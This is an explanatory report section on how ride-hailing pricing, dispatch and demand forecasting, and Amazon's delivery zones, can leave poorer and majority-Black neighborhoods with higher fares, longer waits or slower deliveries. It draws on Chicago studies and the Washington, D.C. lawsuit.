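The best-known study of neighborhood prices also comes from Chicago. Pandey and Caliskan (2020), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, started with about 100 million trips made between November 2018 and September 2019 and kept about 68 million after removing shared rides and incomplete records. They compared the average fare per mile in each of 1,159 census tracts, small areas of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people, with the makeup of the tract's population.

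For each characteristic, they split the tracts into two groups at some threshold, such as 20 percent non-white residents, and calculated Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average fare per mile below the threshold − average above it) ÷ standard deviation of fares

They repeated this at many thresholds and took a weighted average of the results. A negative number means fares were higher where the group made up more of the population. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

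| Share of residents who are | App, by pickup | App, by drop-off | Taxi, by pickup | Taxi, by drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | −0.22 | −0.32 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Below the poverty line | −0.19 | −0.28 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Over 40 | 0.66 | 0.69 | −0.04 | 0.52 |

App fares per mile were thus somewhat higher in poorer and less white areas, and the link with age was about twice as strong as the link with race. The taxi figures for race and poverty are small enough that they could be due to chance. An effect of 0.32 is modest. If fares in two groups of tracts followed bell curves that far apart, a random tract from the more expensive group would have a higher fare than a random tract from the other group about 59 percent of the time.

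Much of the difference in the combined figure seems to come from low fares in a few almost entirely white tracts, rather than from a steady rise in price as the non-white share increases. In an example from Pandey and Caliskan, tracts where less than 60 percent of residents were non-white had fares about 0.15 standard deviations lower than other tracts. The difference was about 0.30 with a cutoff of 20 percent, and about 1.10 with a cutoff of 5 percent.

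Lyft called the analysis "deeply flawed" in a statement to Salon. It objected that the researchers had no data on riders, that speed and demand were more closely related to fares than demographics were, and that race is not a factor in its pricing. The missing rider data would matter if the study claimed that Black riders pay more than white riders on the same trip, but the study is about neighborhoods. Even if race is not a factor in Lyft's pricing, a formula can still charge some neighborhoods more. Kate Lowe, a transportation scholar at the University of Illinois at Chicago, similarly told Block Club Chicago that market mechanisms often "reflect and reinforce structural racism" (*Uber, Lyft charges more for riders going to Chicago's non-white neighborhoods*, 2020).

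Lyft's point about speed and demand is much stronger. Caliskan agreed that these two factors affected prices most, but said that a neighborhood's makeup also had a statistically significant effect (Steinhardt, 2020, *Rideshare Users Pay More in Low-Income and Minority Neighborhoods*). The main calculation cannot separate the effect of makeup from that of speed and demand, because it compares average fares without holding traffic or trip length constant. Trips ending in tracts with a smaller share of white residents took more time per mile, and apps charge for time.

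Trip length could matter even more. Chicago's Yellow Cab charged $3.25 plus $2.25 a mile, or $3.88 a mile for a two-mile ride and $2.58 a mile for a ten-mile ride. With any fixed starting charge, a neighborhood whose residents take short trips will look expensive per mile even if everyone pays by the same formula. Taxi fares also have a starting charge but showed no clear link with race, which is some evidence that trip length doesn't explain the differences in app fares. But taxi trips covered only 820 tracts, and taxi riders may have made different kinds of journeys. The taxi data also needed heavy cleaning because it included more than 1,000 rides recorded at over $1,000 a mile.

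Areas with more trips generally had higher fares, but poorer and less white areas had higher fares despite having fewer trips, so demand does not easily explain the pattern. Pandey and Caliskan suggest that drivers may be so scarce there that prices rise even though few people request rides. An anonymous driver gave them a screenshot of bonus zones near Austin, a poor and almost entirely non-white part of Chicago, and said that prices surged in low-income areas after the company began offering bonuses elsewhere. This is plausible, but it is one driver's account, and the researchers had no data on where available cars were.

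Surge pricing can also raise fares more in better-off districts. Nock and colleagues estimated how rain changed Chicago fares during the morning rush in 2019. The effect ranged from a 2.5 percent decrease to a 21 percent increase, with the largest increases just north of downtown, where the share of residents with jobs was highest. Farther from the center, the increases shrank and eventually became decreases.

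More recent work has not settled the question. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, trained a model on 81 million Chicago app trips from 2023 and used it to estimate what 5.8 million taxi rides would have cost on an app. About 15 percent would clearly have been cheaper and under 1 percent clearly more expensive. The result was unclear for the other 84 percent, as the model's typical error was over $5. The comparison also covers the city as a whole, so it could miss a neighborhood where app rides are consistently expensive. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers’ Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) found that inequalities between Chicago neighborhoods persisted from 2018 to 2023 even as the fare structure changed, but it is mainly about what drivers earn. The 2018–2019 fare gaps may therefore not reflect what riders pay now.

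Taxes on rides can add to what some neighborhoods pay. Leccese studied a ride-hailing tax in *Do Minorities Pay More for Congestion Taxes?* (2022). Leccese's later results, summarized in Hall's *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (2026), show that minority neighborhoods bore a disproportionate share of the tax because they tended to have fewer transit alternatives. People without a good bus route are more likely to keep paying when rides get more expensive, so the same price increase can cost a neighborhood with poor transit more, even if the company charges everyone the same.

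### Requests that never become trips

The Chicago simulation and the fare study rely on trip records, which omit riders who gave up or found no car. There can be many such riders. According to *An empirical investigation of taxi driver response behavior to ride-hailing requests*, 41 percent of ride-hailing requests in New York went unfilled in 2014 and 18 percent in 2015. In the first half of 2015, 99,440 electronic requests failed outside the core of Manhattan. On one day in January 2017, more than 40 percent of requests to DiDi in Shanghai got no response from any driver. These figures are old, and the day in Shanghai may have been unusually bad.

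A low trip count is hard to interpret. Barajas and Brown found much less Uber and Lyft use in Chicago's lower-income communities, but cautioned that people there might not want the rides, might not be able to get them, or both. Long waits can also discourage people from requesting rides, which gives drivers less reason to come.

The problem is most serious in places that drivers avoid altogether. Pandey and Caliskan cite reports of "no-go zones" in Rio de Janeiro, Johannesburg and Atlanta, which Uber drivers avoided for fear of crime. In 2017, Uber tested a feature that let some drivers filter out parts of a city where they did not want to work. By 2020, drivers could also set a destination twice a day and get only riders going that way. Both features let drivers avoid a neighborhood without refusing requests from it.

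Fear of crime is sometimes genuine. The reports from Johannesburg followed attacks on Uber drivers. In the United States, Uber counted seven fatal physical assaults on drivers in 1.3 billion rides in 2018. That rate is very low, but it leaves out robberies and does not measure the risk in a particular district of another country. A ride-hailing company could compare the danger in each area with the service that area loses, but outsiders cannot because companies do not publish which areas they treat as unsafe or where they send drivers.

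If an app blocked a neighborhood completely, there would be no trips to record there, even if people wanted rides. A replay of recorded trips would have no riders there, and a study of fares would have no prices to average. Pandey and Caliskan cite a 2019 news story about a Brazilian app whose drivers went into São Paulo's no-go zones.

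## Why can a system that ignores race serve some neighborhoods worse?

Dispatch software can follow the same rules for every rider and still leave some neighborhoods with longer waits. A rider's wait depends largely on how many idle vehicles are nearby, and a system designed to keep the average wait short places more vehicles where requests are frequent. In a segregated city, request rates can differ sharply between Black and white neighborhoods, so a racial gap in waits can appear even if the system has no data on race. A wealthy suburb with few requests would have long waits for the same reason.

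### Why vehicles are farther away in quiet places

Suppose that idle vehicles lie scattered at random, with an average of ρ per square kilometer, and that the system follows the closest-available rule. The nearest vehicle is more than *r* kilometers away only if a circle of radius *r* around the rider contains no vehicles. The circle has an area of πr², so it contains ρπr² vehicles on average, and for random scatter the chance that it contains none is exp(−ρπr²). Adding up this chance over all distances gives the average distance to the nearest vehicle:

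average distance = ∫₀^∞ exp(−ρπr²) dr = 1 ÷ (2√ρ)

The average travel distance is 500 meters with one idle vehicle per square kilometer and 250 meters with four. Each of the four vehicles has a quarter of the area to cover, and a patch with a quarter of the area is half as wide. Under this square-root law, average travel distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of idle vehicles per unit of area. Edward Blum, who led the New York fire project that developed the law for fire engines, put it as "Distance is the square root of area" (Green and Kolesar, 2004, *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*).

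Kolesar and Blum's *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances* (1973) confirmed the law for fire engines with theoretical models, simulations and measurements. For ride-hailing, *Optimizing Pricing, Repositioning, En-Route Time, and Idle Time in Ride-Hailing Systems* (2021) credits the economist Richard Arnott with pointing out the same relationship in 1996. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) divides the distance by the car's speed to get a pickup time, and finds that the formula is a good approximation even with few idle drivers.

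The numbers depend on a city's shape and how vehicles accelerate. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, fitted a more flexible curve to Uber's Manhattan data, partly because the island is so long and narrow that it is somewhere between a line and a plane. In a field experiment with New York fire engines, described in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*, travel time on short runs grew with the square root of distance rather than in direct proportion to it, because the engines were still gaining speed. Quadrupling the number of engines would cut travel time on such runs by about 29 percent, rather than by half.

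### Sixteen vehicles for two zones

A small invented example shows what the law does to a system that minimizes the average wait. Two zones have equal areas. The busy zone sends 90 requests an hour and the quiet zone sends 10, and the operator has 16 idle vehicles to divide between them. In a zone with *n* idle vehicles, the wait is *k*/√*n*, where *k* is a constant that depends on the zone's size and the vehicles' speed. The operator therefore minimizes

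average wait = (90 × k/√n₁ + 10 × k/√n₂) ÷ 100, with n₁ + n₂ = 16

An extra vehicle in a zone with n vehicles and λ requests an hour cuts the total wait by about λk ÷ (2n^(3/2)). At the best split, this reduction is the same in both zones, because otherwise moving a vehicle would shorten the total wait. Setting the two reductions equal gives n₁/n₂ = (90/10)^(2/3), or about 4.33, so the busy zone gets 13 vehicles and the quiet zone gets 3. Riders in the quiet zone therefore wait √(13/3), or about 2.1, times as long as riders in the busy zone.

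If *k* is 12 minutes, the best split and its two neighbors look like this:

| Vehicles, busy zone | Vehicles, quiet zone | Wait, busy zone | Wait, quiet zone | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 3.2 min | 8.5 min | 3.73 min |
| 13 | 3 | 3.3 min | 6.9 min | 3.69 min |
| 12 | 4 | 3.5 min | 6.0 min | 3.72 min |

Moving a fourth vehicle into the quiet zone would shorten the wait there by almost a minute and lengthen the overall average wait by less than two seconds. The operator still keeps it in the busy zone because the objective is only to minimize the average. With other objectives, the operator would divide the vehicles differently.

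In general, the number of vehicles a zone gets is proportional to its requests raised to the power two-thirds, and its wait is inversely proportional to the cube root of its requests. A zone with an eighth of another's requests gets a quarter as many vehicles and waits twice as long. When zones differ in size, the same rule applies to vehicles and requests per square kilometer.

The quiet zone has 3 vehicles for every 10 requests, compared with about 1.4 in the busy zone. A company could truthfully say that it gives the quiet zone more than a proportional share of its fleet, even though riders there wait twice as long.

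The example assumes that vehicles never cross between zones and that cars finishing trips keep the number of idle vehicles steady. Letting cars cross the boundary would narrow the gap. But if the number of idle vehicles in the quiet zone varies at random around an average of three, the zone has none about 5 percent of the time, and riders then wait longer than the formula predicts. The ratio also depends on the distance law, and would be about 1.6 if travel time behaved as it did on the short fire runs, or 3 if all the cars and riders were along a single road. Riders in the quiet zone would still wait longer in each case.

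The 2.1 figure is thus an illustration rather than an estimate for any company. Uber and Lyft also use earnings and other factors to match riders with drivers, and their drivers choose where to wait. Still, the model predicts longer waits in areas with few requests, such as Chicago's Far South Side, and waits there are longer.

### When long waits drive riders away

So far, the number of requests has been fixed, but some riders give up when waits get longer. Let *e* be the elasticity of requests with respect to the wait, so a 1 percent longer wait reduces requests by *e* percent. Suppose *e* is 1 and a large workplace in the quiet zone closes, which reduces requests there by 10 percent.

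After the zone loses 10 percent of its requests, the operator cuts the zone's vehicles by about two-thirds of that percentage, or 6.7 percent. By the square-root law, the wait rises by about half the percentage cut in vehicles, or 3.3 percent, and another 3.3 percent of requests disappear. The next two rounds remove about 1.1 percent and 0.4 percent, and the total loss of requests approaches 15 percent as the rounds continue.

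Each round is *e*/3 times the size of the one before, so the original fall is magnified by

1 + e/3 + (e/3)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − e/3)

When *e* is small, each round is much smaller than the last, and the loop settles close to where it began. The multiplier is 1.2 when *e* is 0.5 and 3 when *e* is 2. At 2.7 it is 10, so even a 1 percent fall becomes a serious loss of service. As *e* approaches 3, each round is almost as large as the last, and the multiplier grows without limit. At 3 or above, the loop never settles, and the operator keeps withdrawing vehicles until the quiet zone has none or something outside the model stops the process.

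The formula assumes that the operator repeatedly minimizes the average wait for current requests and ignores how this affects future ones. With a fixed fleet and the same *e* in both zones, the formula gives the exact ratio of requests between the zones. It slightly overstates the fall in the quiet zone's requests, because vehicles that leave go to the busy zone, where each extra vehicle helps less than the last. With 3 of the 16 vehicles in the quiet zone and *e* equal to 1, the multiplier for small changes is about 1.4 instead of 1.5. The difference disappears when the quiet zone is a small part of a large fleet.

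Because of the loop, request counts can also understate how much people in the quiet zone want the service. Suppose the busy zone would send nine times as many requests as the quiet zone if waits were equal. When *e* is 1, the loop settles with 27 times as many requests from the busy zone, and waits in the quiet zone are three times as long. Anyone looking only at the requests would underestimate the quiet zone's demand, relative to the busy zone's, by a factor of three.

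Measured elasticities are far below 3. Lyft randomly varied the prices and waits it showed customers in 13 American cities, adding at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds to the wait for some customers. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) reports an elasticity of about 0.043 over 14.8 million app sessions, which gives a multiplier of 1.01. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) studies riders in Prague who chose among offers with different prices and waits. It estimates elasticities of 0.89 by day and 0.48 in the evening, which give multipliers of about 1.4 and 1.2. The Lyft study has the stronger design because the company assigned the waits at random.

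Both studies measure whether someone who has already opened the app books a ride. They leave out people who stop opening it after months of bad service, or who buy a car, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much. Goldszmidt and colleagues also found that the elasticity was larger when waits were longer, which would strengthen the loop in places that already have poor service.

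But riders without alternatives may keep requesting cars however long they wait. Goldszmidt and colleagues found that people near other transportation were more sensitive to time, and Hall reports a similar pattern for prices. The loop would be weaker in places without alternatives, but the people there would put up with the longest waits. CNT thinks such a loop is likely in Chicago and compares it to bus service cuts that drive away passengers and lead to more cuts. It didn't measure the loop, though, and its nine days of wait data couldn't show one developing.

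### What trip records leave out

A company that moves idle cars in advance needs to forecast where requests will come from. If it trains the forecast on completed trips, the forecast carries over past shortages, because a trip could take place only if a car was available. Statisticians call such records censored because they show demand only up to the limit of supply.

Even a forecast that starts out correct can drift downward this way. Suppose 8 people in a zone want a ride in half of the hours and 12 in the other half, and the company sends enough cars for the average of 10. It records 8 trips in the slow hours and 10 in the busy ones, for an average of 9. If it then plans for 9, the recorded average falls to 8.5, and it keeps falling toward 8 as the company repeats the process. The forecast looks accurate throughout because the company checks it against trips limited by its own supply.

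This example leaves out the safety margin that a real company would probably keep. A ride-hailing company can count failed requests as well as completed trips, but even together these miss some demand. Ghili and Kumar (2021) point out in *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness* that people who expect high prices or long waits may not open the app at all. The share of app users who get a ride could then be similar in every neighborhood, even if one had far more unmet demand.

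Researchers have mostly studied this problem in shared bike and scooter systems. Gammelli and Rodrigues (2020), in *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes*, trained a model that treats a recorded count as a minimum for demand when supply may have limited it. Their tests on artificial and real data showed that forecasts were biased unless the model accounted for that limit.

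Paul, Flynn and Overney (2023), in *Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility*, studied scooter trips with city planners in Providence, Rhode Island. Trip records can show the wrong starting place because riders may walk some distance to a scooter, and they leave out people who can't find one. The method models how people choose a vehicle to estimate both kinds of hidden demand. In computer experiments with incomplete availability, it was more accurate than earlier methods. According to *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (2025), many forecasting studies still treat recorded use as demand.

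### Forecasts that run low in Black neighborhoods

A forecast can be too low in some neighborhoods even when it is compared only with trips that took place. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction*, divided part of Chicago into 175 one-kilometer-wide squares, 73 of them majority-Black. They trained several models on hourly trips from November 2018 to July 2019 and tested them on trips from late August to December 2019. One model, a standard neural network, used past trips, the time and the weather, but no information about residents. On average, its forecasts were 35 percent too low in the majority-Black squares and about 1 percent too high elsewhere.

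Some of the 35 percent may come from how the team scored errors, because the figure leaves out hours when a square had no trips. If a square had no trips in half of its hours and two trips in each of the others, a constant forecast of one trip an hour would be right on average but would score as 50 percent too low. Quiet squares are more likely to have empty hours.

Another result doesn't have this problem. In majority-Black squares, the network's forecasts were off by an average of 1.81 trips an hour, compared with 1.36 for ARIMA, an older statistical method. In the other squares, the network did better, with an average error of 9.61 trips compared with ARIMA's 11.31. Switching from ARIMA to the network would have improved the average forecast for the city but worsened forecasts in majority-Black squares.

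Zheng and colleagues attribute the low forecasts to the error measure used in training, which penalized percentage errors. In a square that alternates between one trip and three, a forecast of two is 100 percent too high when there is one trip but only 33 percent too low when there are three. The forecast that minimizes the squared percentage errors is 1.2 trips, well below the true average of 2. In a square that alternates between 101 and 103 trips, the best forecast is almost exactly 102. The measure therefore lowers forecasts mainly in squares with few trips, regardless of who lives there, and Chicago's majority-Black squares had far fewer trips than the others.

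The team then added a penalty during training whenever percentage errors rose or fell with the Black share of the population. This reduced the difference between the two groups of squares from 36 percentage points to 8, while the average error for all squares rose only from 6.36 to 6.37 trips. Adding facts about residents as inputs, without a penalty, did not make the forecasts more accurate. A penalty based on income instead of race removed almost all of the racial difference, probably because the poorer squares and the majority-Black squares were largely the same.

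Correcting the forecast therefore required information about residents that the original network lacked. Privacy rules and other regulations often restrict such data, so another Chicago study, *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025), tries to correct forecasts without it.

Evidence from other services is limited. *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* (2026) forecast use of new bike-share stations in New York and found errors about twice as large in low-income areas as in high-income ones, but it compared only two stations with six. Zheng and colleagues argue that low forecasts would lead to fewer cars, fewer trips and still lower forecasts. They tested only the forecasts and did not measure the effect on riders' waits.

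### Where drivers choose to wait

In the two-zone example, the operator places every vehicle. Drivers who choose where to work tend to concentrate even more in busy areas, according to Ghili and Kumar's model. Suppose drivers first spread out in proportion to requests. They all wait equally long for an assignment, but those in the quiet zone drive farther to each pickup and so complete fewer trips an hour. Some move to the busy zone, which makes pickups in the quiet zone longer still and gives the remaining drivers more reason to leave. An area with twice the demand of another of the same size might end up with three times as many drivers, and in some cases a quiet area gets none.

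To test the model, Ghili and Kumar looked for signs of unmet demand in trip records. They reasoned that most people who travel into an area also leave it, so if an app carries many more people in than out, some of them probably couldn't get an acceptable ride back. In July 2017, Lyft carried about 60 passengers out of Staten Island, an outlying part of New York City, for every 100 it carried in.

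Convenient alternatives for leaving, such as a bus, probably don't explain Lyft's imbalance, because Uber's passengers had the same alternatives and Uber had no comparable imbalance that month. Uber was then about four times Lyft's size in the city. A year later, when Lyft had grown, its imbalance had largely gone. Across New York, the ratio of outgoing to incoming trips was lower in quieter areas, and the difference was greater for smaller companies. This is good evidence that drivers crowding into busy places reduces service elsewhere, although it doesn't measure how much longer riders wait.

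The advantage of size comes from the square-root law. When a company has more cars everywhere, pickups become shorter, and drivers lose less by working in a quiet area. Ghili and Kumar estimate that a company needs roughly 3.3 to 3.6 million rides a month in New York to avoid the imbalance. Breaking up a large company or limiting its size could therefore harm the outer districts most.

*Effect of trip attributes on ridehailing driver trip request acceptance* (2024) estimated that drivers wanted an extra $3.60 to accept a short trip for each additional minute of driving to the pickup. For long trips, they wanted extra pay only if the pickup took more than eight minutes. Drivers are therefore most likely to turn down requests for short errands in quiet neighborhoods.

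### Trips to quiet places and the price of a ride

The destination matters to drivers too, because a trip can leave them far from their next request. In another invented case, two trips each take 20 minutes and pay $15. One ends downtown, where the driver waits 5 minutes for another request, and the other ends in a suburb, where the wait is 25 minutes. Counting the wait, the downtown trip pays $36 an hour and the suburban trip $20. A driver who can see the destination has a reason to decline the suburban trip, and software that accounts for a driver's future earnings would also rank it lower.

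*Evaluation of Ride-Sourcing Search Frictions and Driver Productivity* (2018) found that drivers' idle time exceeded 20 minutes in suburban areas. Riders there may also wait a long time, because drivers and riders are spread thinly and the nearest free car may be far away. How much one-way trips add to the service gap between neighborhoods is an open question.

Paying drivers more can bring them to quiet areas, but riders may have to cover some of the cost. In Ghili and Kumar's model, a company profits most by paying drivers more in quiet areas, charging riders there more and keeping a smaller margin on each ride. Even then, service remains worse than in busy areas, because the company also loses money when its drivers make long pickups. Such pricing could help explain why fares per mile are higher in Chicago's poorer and less white neighborhoods, though nobody has tested this explanation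 against the companies' own records.

Surge pricing works over shorter periods. When cars run short, a higher price discourages some requests and keeps a few cars idle, which prevents the spiral of ever longer pickups. Castillo and colleagues, one of whom worked for Uber, found signs of that spiral in the company's Manhattan data from the winter of 2016–17. Once spare capacity fell below a threshold, pickup times, cancellations and the share of unserved customers rose steeply. *Who Benefits From Surge Pricing?* (Castillo 2025) later used a model based on Uber data to estimate the total benefit of surge pricing at 2.15 percent of gross revenue, compared with a uniform price. Some neighborhoods could still lose, particularly those where many riders can't afford the surge.

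Valuing waiting time by what riders will pay to avoid it can also favor places where riders have more money. Buchholz and colleagues estimated that riders in Prague valued an hour of waiting at $14.93 for trips in the city center and $7.94 for other trips. If an operator weighted waiting time by those values in the two-zone example, with the busy zone as the center, the quiet zone's wait would rise from 2.1 to about 2.6 times the busy zone's.

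## Which neighborhoods do delivery networks leave out?

Parcel companies often decide in advance which areas will get their fastest service, so one household can have same-day delivery while another across the street waits two days or more. In ride-hailing, by contrast, a customer in a quiet district can usually get a car, though the wait may be long. Two well-documented delivery cases involve Amazon, one about its same-day delivery maps in 2016 and a later one about two ZIP codes in Washington, D.C.

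### Why fast delivery stops at a line

A parcel is cheap to deliver when the depot is near and many neighbors have ordered too. The van's drive from the depot to the neighborhood and back costs the same whether it carries ten parcels or a hundred, and the driving between stops gets shorter as orders get closer together.

In a hypothetical example, a van and its driver cost 60 cents a minute, and each delivery takes 3 minutes at the door. Two ZIP codes, Near and Far, have equal areas. Near is 10 minutes from the depot and has 60 orders, with 2 minutes of driving per stop. Far is 30 minutes away and has 12 orders. Because Far has a fifth as many orders in the same area, its stops are √5 times as far apart, by the same geometry as the square-root law, and the driving takes about 4.5 minutes per stop.

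| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Drive out and back | 20 min | 60 min |
| Driving between stops and delivering | 300 min | 90 min |
| Time per parcel | 5.3 min | 12.5 min |
| Cost per parcel | $3.20 | $7.50 |

Suppose the company offers fast delivery wherever it costs $6 a parcel or less. Far would qualify with 18 orders, but with 17 the cost would be $6.17 and nobody there would get the service. In the ride-hailing model, where waits are inversely proportional to the cube root of requests, going from 18 requests to 17 would lengthen the wait by only about 2 percent. Costs rise gradually in both businesses as demand falls. Parcel delivery has a sharp cutoff because the company makes a yes-or-no decision for a whole ZIP code, while a ride-hailing app quotes a separate wait and price for each request.

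A company could charge distant customers more instead of leaving them out. But in 2016 Amazon charged every Prime member the same $99 a year (MIT Technology Review, *Amazon Prime or Amazon Redline?*, 2016).

The choice of carrier can also limit where a company delivers. Brueck (2016) reported that Amazon could not send same-day parcels through the postal system, so it relied on its own drivers and local couriers. Amazon told GeekWire that coverage depended partly on whether its carriers could deliver until 9 p.m. every day, including Sundays. A ZIP code where no courier would work those hours could go without same-day delivery even if it had many orders.

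Central neighborhoods aren't always the cheapest to serve. *Urban context and delivery performance* (2024) found that Amazon's vans in Boston and Seattle took longest per stop downtown, and cites a study of downtown Seattle in which parcel drivers spent an average of 138 seconds looking for parking. A company may also have reason to serve low-demand neighborhoods early. In *Sequential Service Region Design with Capacity-Constrained Investment and Spillover Effect*, Chen, Chu and Zhang (2026) modeled a company that can open only a few regions at a time, and the most valuable sequences opened smaller or lower-demand regions first. But their model requires the company to open every region eventually, so it can't show which ones a real company would never serve.

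### The same-day maps of 2016

In April 2016, Bloomberg compared the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery with census data on race. Amazon's website let customers look up only one ZIP code at a time, but the full list was in the page's source code, according to Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016). In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in the service area. In New York, Amazon left out the Bronx and some majority-Black parts of Queens. Fortune (2016) reported that in Chicago the service covered about 2.2 million people but left out about half a million on the mostly Black South Side.

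Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon used race to decide where to deliver, and an Amazon vice president said demographics played no role. Besides carriers, the company said it considered the distance to the nearest warehouse, local demand and the number of Prime members in an area. In segregated cities, all of these can differ between Black and white neighborhoods.

In Boston, Amazon left out three ZIP codes covering the mostly Black neighborhood of Roxbury while serving the neighborhoods on every side of it. Distance from the warehouse can't be the whole reason, because wherever the warehouse was, some of the places Amazon served were farther away. A shortage of members or of willing couriers could still account for the gap, but Bloomberg's reporters couldn't check because Amazon refused to tell them where its members and warehouses were.

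Amazon said the ZIP codes it left out typically had too few members to justify sending vans, and that it would extend service as more neighbors joined. But same-day delivery is one reason to join, so places without it may gain members more slowly. This resembles the loop in which long waits discourage ride requests, except that Amazon can end it immediately by adding a ZIP code to its list.

Amazon announced within a week that it would serve Roxbury (Farrington, 2016, *Amazon Extends Same-Day Delivery To Previously Excluded Boston Area*). By May 6, same-day delivery had reached Roxbury, and Amazon had promised it in every ZIP code of the 27 cities where it offered the service (Engadget, 2016, *Amazon promises to eliminate racial gaps in delivery areas*). The company still had to find carriers for the added ZIP codes (Vanian, 2016, *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor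 Areas*). The quick reversal suggests that these neighborhoods were possible to serve, but less profitable or less convenient.

People at Amazon chose the criteria that led to the exclusions. Software may have applied those criteria to each ZIP code, but the company's managers changed the result only under public pressure.

### Two ZIP codes in Washington

Washington was one of the cities in Bloomberg's analysis. According to the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, Amazon stopped using its branded trucks in ZIP codes 20019 and 20020 in June 2022 and left all deliveries there to outside carriers such as UPS and the postal service. Both ZIP codes are east of the Anacostia River, and Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* describes them as majority Black and low-income.

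According to *Lawsuit*, an Associated Press report (Hadero, 2024), about 48,000 Prime members lived there, nearly half the population. The shortage of members that Amazon had blamed in 2016 is therefore an unlikely explanation here. Residents also had few shops nearby, which made deliveries more important to them.

The attorney general, Brian Schwalb, gave these figures for Prime packages that arrived within two days of checkout:

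| | 2021, before the change | 2023, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code 20019 | More than 72% (both ZIP codes together) | 25% |
| ZIP code 20020 | More than 72% (both ZIP codes together) | 24% |
| Whole city | Lower than in 2023 | More than 74% |

The change of carrier is by far the most likely reason deliveries slowed sharply in these two ZIP codes. A general slowdown can't explain it, because deliveries got faster across the city over the same period. The percentages remain the attorney general's allegations because the case settled without a trial.

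Members in the two ZIP codes had ordered more than 4.5 million packages over four years. If they ordered at a steady pace, the drop would mean roughly half a million more packages a year took longer than two days.

Amazon replied that it had delivered nearly 1.5 million Prime-eligible products there within two days since 2022. This total is consistent with the low percentages because a quarter of a very large number of packages is still a large number, one package can hold several products, and the count may include the months of 2022 before the change.

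### Driver safety as a reason

Amazon said it had changed its operations for the "sole reason" of protecting drivers, after what it called "specific and targeted acts against drivers delivering Amazon packages" in the two ZIP codes. It also called the change deliberate, so by its own account the exclusion was a management decision, not a side effect of software minimizing delivery costs.

Protecting drivers from attack is a serious reason to change a delivery route, but UPS and postal workers were still carrying parcels through the same streets in the two ZIP codes. Amazon's switch to these carriers could have prevented attacks if the attackers were looking for its branded trucks. If they wanted the parcels, the switch may have moved some of the danger to other companies' drivers.

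In the statements reporters quoted, Amazon didn't say how many attacks there had been. To judge whether the danger justified the loss of service, outsiders would need figures such as the number of attacks per thousand deliveries in these ZIP codes and in the rest of the city, before and after the switch. The same problem arises with the areas that ride-hailing drivers avoid.

Amazon had narrower options. It told Smart Cities Dive that it sometimes limits deliveries to daylight hours for safety. Doing so would have delayed some parcels, but probably fewer than withdrawing its own trucks altogether, and it might have been enough if most attacks happened after dark.

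Amazon told the same outlet that it constantly reviews safety, weather, volume and speed and adjusts its service as they change. Yet the exclusion lasted almost four years, until April 2026. The public record doesn't show whether the danger persisted all that time or whether it passed without the reviews leading Amazon to restore service.

### What the lawsuits were about

Schwalb sued Amazon in December 2024, accusing it of deceiving customers, not of racial discrimination. He accepted that the company could change its operations to protect workers, but said it could not do so "in secret" when customers were paying for the service it had cut, as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Accused Of Duping Prime Subs In Washington, D.C*. He alleged that Amazon kept charging the full membership price, did not tell new members about the exclusion, and led people who complained to believe the delays were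 accidental. Amazon denied that its practices were "discriminatory or deceptive" and said it showed customers an expected delivery date as they shopped.

Both points could be true. A customer who sees a delivery date five days away knows that this parcel will be slow, but can't tell that the company has withdrawn its trucks from the whole area and that the next parcel will probably be slow too.

Amazon settled the case on October 1, 2026. It agreed to pay $7.25 million in refunds and $1 million in penalties, according to the attorney general's announcement, reprinted by Prince Of Petworth (2026) in *DC AG*. The refunds return nearly half of the membership fees that affected residents paid during the exclusion. Split equally among 48,000 members, they would come to about $150 each, slightly more than the $139 annual fee.

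The settlement also requires safeguards so that customers can make informed decisions if Amazon excludes areas again. Going by the announcement, Amazon may still exclude areas in the future if it discloses this. Disclosure would help residents decide whether Prime was worth the money, but it would not speed up their deliveries.

Five Prime members from the same ZIP codes sued separately in federal court in Washington State. *Amazon Lawsuit Alleges Prime Members in Certain Zip Codes Denied Fast Shipping* describes their allegation that Amazon had excluded ZIP codes across the country over driver safety. Judge Kymberly Evanson dismissed the case on March 6, 2026, and gave them until April 6 to amend the complaint. The members had not identified any promise about how often they would get two-day delivery, according to Top Class Actions (2026), and some had kept their memberships after learning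 of the slower service. The ruling concerned Amazon's promises, so it did not establish whether the company had excluded other ZIP codes.

### Refusals inside the service area

A neighborhood inside the delivery boundary can still get worse service, and software may decide this one order at a time. Suppose a van has an hour left in the day and can deliver either one parcel to a customer 25 minutes away or four parcels to customers who live near the depot and each other. Software that maximizes the number of deliveries will always choose the four. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service*, note that systems with this objective favor customers close to the depot or to other customers. The distant neighborhood can get worse service without any manager deciding to exclude it, and its residents may find only that the same-day option is rarely available.

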